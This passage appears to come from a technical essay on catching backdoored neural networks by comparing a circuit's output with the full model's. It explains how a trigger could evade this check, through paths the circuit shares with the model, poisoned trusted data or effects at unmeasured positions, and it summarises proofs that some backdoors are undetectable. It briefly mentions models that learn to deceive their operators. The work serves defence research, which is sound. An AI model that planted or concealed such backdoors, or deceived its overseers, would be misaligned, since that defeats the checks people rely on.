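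Restoring the ten edges lowered the circuit's average logit difference from 2.72 to 1.62, compared with the model's 2.12. The circuit went from 0.60 too high to 0.50 too low, so the restored path is relevant, but restoring it barely reduced the size of the average gap. With three mentions, restoring 20 edges reduced the gap much more, from 1.95 to 0.25.

After finding a path, the defender can check whether it also varies on trusted inputs, which would suggest that the circuit is incomplete. They can also edit the flagged input to see which words activate the path. If "kiss", "necklace" and "ring" all activate it and "drink" doesn't, the path responds to a meaningful category. If only one odd string activates it and the model then gives a fixed, unrelated answer, a backdoor becomes much more likely.

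This still can't establish where the mechanism came from, because an attacker can choose a meaningful category as the trigger, like the software engineer in Keenan and colleagues' experiments, and ordinary training can produce strange responses to rare strings. Restoration also can't help with an input the detector never flagged. If the defender permanently adds the restored edge to prevent further alarms, the circuit will reproduce any backdoor that uses only that edge and others already in the circuit.

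### Circuits with guarantees

Another way to reduce false alarms is to require a circuit to match the model throughout a region of inputs, and not just on samples. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for small image classifiers. They place a circuit and the full network side by side, feed both the same input, and use software for verifying neural networks to prove that the outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ. In symbols, with ε as the size of the region around each image x_j:

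‖C(z) − M(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within distance ε of x_j

When Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits using samples alone, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits met this condition, depending on the dataset. When they built proof into the search, all of the circuits met it and were only 2% to 26% larger on average. But the average search took between 3 and 50 minutes instead of under a second. They acknowledge that current verification methods can't handle the largest models.

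*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead offers a guarantee about whether a search selects the same components when its data change. When the researchers repeated the search on shifted versions of ImageNet, its circuits overlapped more than ordinary ones on most versions. A search can select the same components each time and still produce a circuit whose output is far from the model's, so this stability wouldn't by itself limit false alarms.

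Hadad and colleagues' guarantee means that a defender who measures the score the same way and sets the threshold at δ will never get a false alarm from inside the region. But the guarantee covers every input there, including triggered ones. If an attacker's trigger is a pixel change small enough to stay within ε of a clean image, the circuit must reproduce the backdoor's effect to within δ, so the detector will miss the trigger.

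### How a trigger can leave the score low

A trigger goes undetected if it changes the circuit's output in the same way as the model's. For example, an attacker could retrain a duplicate token head so that, when a trigger word is present, it marks the recipient's name as the repeated one. The later heads then operate normally on the wrong name. If the circuit keeps all the edges involved, both outputs change together. The logit difference might go from 3.5 to −3.5 in the model and from 3.1 to −3.1 in the circuit, so the gap is 0.4 with or without the trigger. Full causal scrubbing can expose some such triggers because it also replaces the values on retained edges.

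For a trigger to be missed, its signal also has to reach the retrained head through the circuit. Nainani and colleagues describe Wang and colleagues' circuit as having a path to the duplicate token heads only from the giver's second mention. A trigger word elsewhere in the sentence couldn't reach those heads, so the circuit would give the normal answer and the score would rise. The same missing paths cause the false alarms on sentences that repeat the recipient's name. Each edge the defender restores to prevent those alarms gives a trigger another path that the circuit shares with the model.

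A trigger can also escape detection if the trusted set contains it. Suppose ablating the backdoor's edge t has no effect on clean inputs but causes a divergence of 3.1 nats on triggered ones. If a fraction q of the trusted inputs contain the trigger, removing t raises the average divergence by 3.1q nats. ACDC with a threshold of 0.01 nats will keep t if q is at least about 0.3%, and the circuit will then respond to the trigger as the full model does. This is a particular risk if the defender takes the trusted set from the model's training data, which an attacker may have poisoned.

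Raising ACDC's threshold to 0.05 nats would exclude edge t unless at least 1.6% of the fitting inputs were triggered. But the search would also drop a harmless edge with an equally large effect on 1% of clean inputs, and those inputs would cause false alarms. A search based only on average effects can't distinguish the two edges.

Finally, the trigger may change something that the score doesn't measure, such as the logits of tokens that a logit difference leaves out. KL divergence covers every token in the vocabulary, but only at the position where the defender computes it. If a trigger makes a model write a flawed line of code 200 tokens into an otherwise normal answer, the divergence at the first token of the answer could be zero.

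The defender could instead score every position after the model has written the answer, since one pass over the complete text gives the outputs at every position. As with several circuits, the defender would have to calibrate the threshold for the highest score. If each of 200 positions independently had a 1% false alarm rate, 87% of clean answers would raise at least one alarm. The circuit would also have to reproduce the model's output throughout the text. A circuit that only chooses between names will probably diverge from the model at most other positions, with or without a trigger.

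An attacker who knows that a defender uses this score may also try to keep it low, so the detector may perform worse against that attacker than in tests on backdoors that weren't designed to evade it.

### Theoretical limits

Some backdoors are provably hard to detect under particular assumptions about what the defender can see and do. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives two main constructions. One can add a backdoor to any classifier by using digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. A verification procedure runs alongside the classifier and overrides its output when part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, no efficient algorithm that can only query the classifier can detect the backdoor.

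A detector with access to the weights has a much better chance of catching this backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the verification procedure from someone who inspects the model. Verification always fails on clean inputs, so its result never changes. A circuit search should therefore leave it out, and a triggered input should get a high score.

Their other construction is undetectable even to a defender with the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple classifier that computes many random cosine features of the input, adds them up with learned weights and returns the sign of the total. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers that define the features. Adding a secret pattern to an input then flips the sign of every feature, and therefore the classification. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many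 dimensions) are hard to solve. A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, under a different hardness assumption.

This proof concerns telling a backdoored model from a clean one, so it doesn't rule out recognising a triggered input. But the divergence score would still fail, because the classifier's total is a sum of contributions, as in the additive example, and the trigger flips the sign of every contribution c_e. If the ablation values are zero, a clean gap of r becomes −r, and its absolute value stays the same.

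Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the detector's own task, judging a particular input with full access to the model. They define it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which answers 0 or 1.
2. A trigger x\* is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* that gives the wrong answer on x\* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
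4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, and has to tell which.

The trigger has to be random because an attacker who knew it before choosing f could start with a function that already treats it specially and then remove that treatment, and the defender couldn't tell which function was the original. Christiano and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't fit a model that learns during training to deceive its operators, because its bad behaviour doesn't have to work for a randomly chosen trigger.

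With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker may choose from. (The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination.) The defender learns several new functions, each from a small sample of the given function's outputs, and checks whether most of them disagree with the given function on the input. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class, an efficient defence exists.

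No efficient defence works in general for Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates rather than parts of a neural network. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random, changes its output on the trigger and scrambles the result. No efficient detector can then do noticeably better than guessing.

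This result applies to detectors with access to the weights, including the divergence score, but it concerns the worst case. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, although they find it more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in an informal sense. A defender who can also see how the function was made may do better, since the attacker's original secret key would reveal the trigger in this construction.

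They also give an example in which the way a function computes its answer is enough to catch the trigger. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches an answer. If all inputs are equally likely and the tree isn't too large, the defender can flag any input that takes unusually many tests, because a rare exception usually has to be deep in the tree.

Thomas Read found an example in which a similar check on logic gates fails. Let f = x₄x₃ for four bits, where multiplication means "and" and ∨ means "or". The backdoored version is

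f\* = ((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃

This simplifies to x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃, so it differs from f only on the input (1, 1, 1, 0). With 20 bits, the same pattern differs from its original on only about one input in a million. Yet every gate receives each possible combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so no gate behaves unusually on the trigger.

Comparing the circuit's output with the full model's could still catch this trigger, depending on the value used to ablate x₁. Replacing x₁ with 0 turns f\* back into f, so the circuit disagrees with f\* only on the trigger. Replacing x₁ with 1 gives x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃, which agrees with f\* on the trigger and disagrees only on the harmless input (0, 1, 1, 0). In the 20-bit version, each replacement changes the output on one input in about a million, so a defender testing random clean inputs would almost certainly find both circuits equally faithful.
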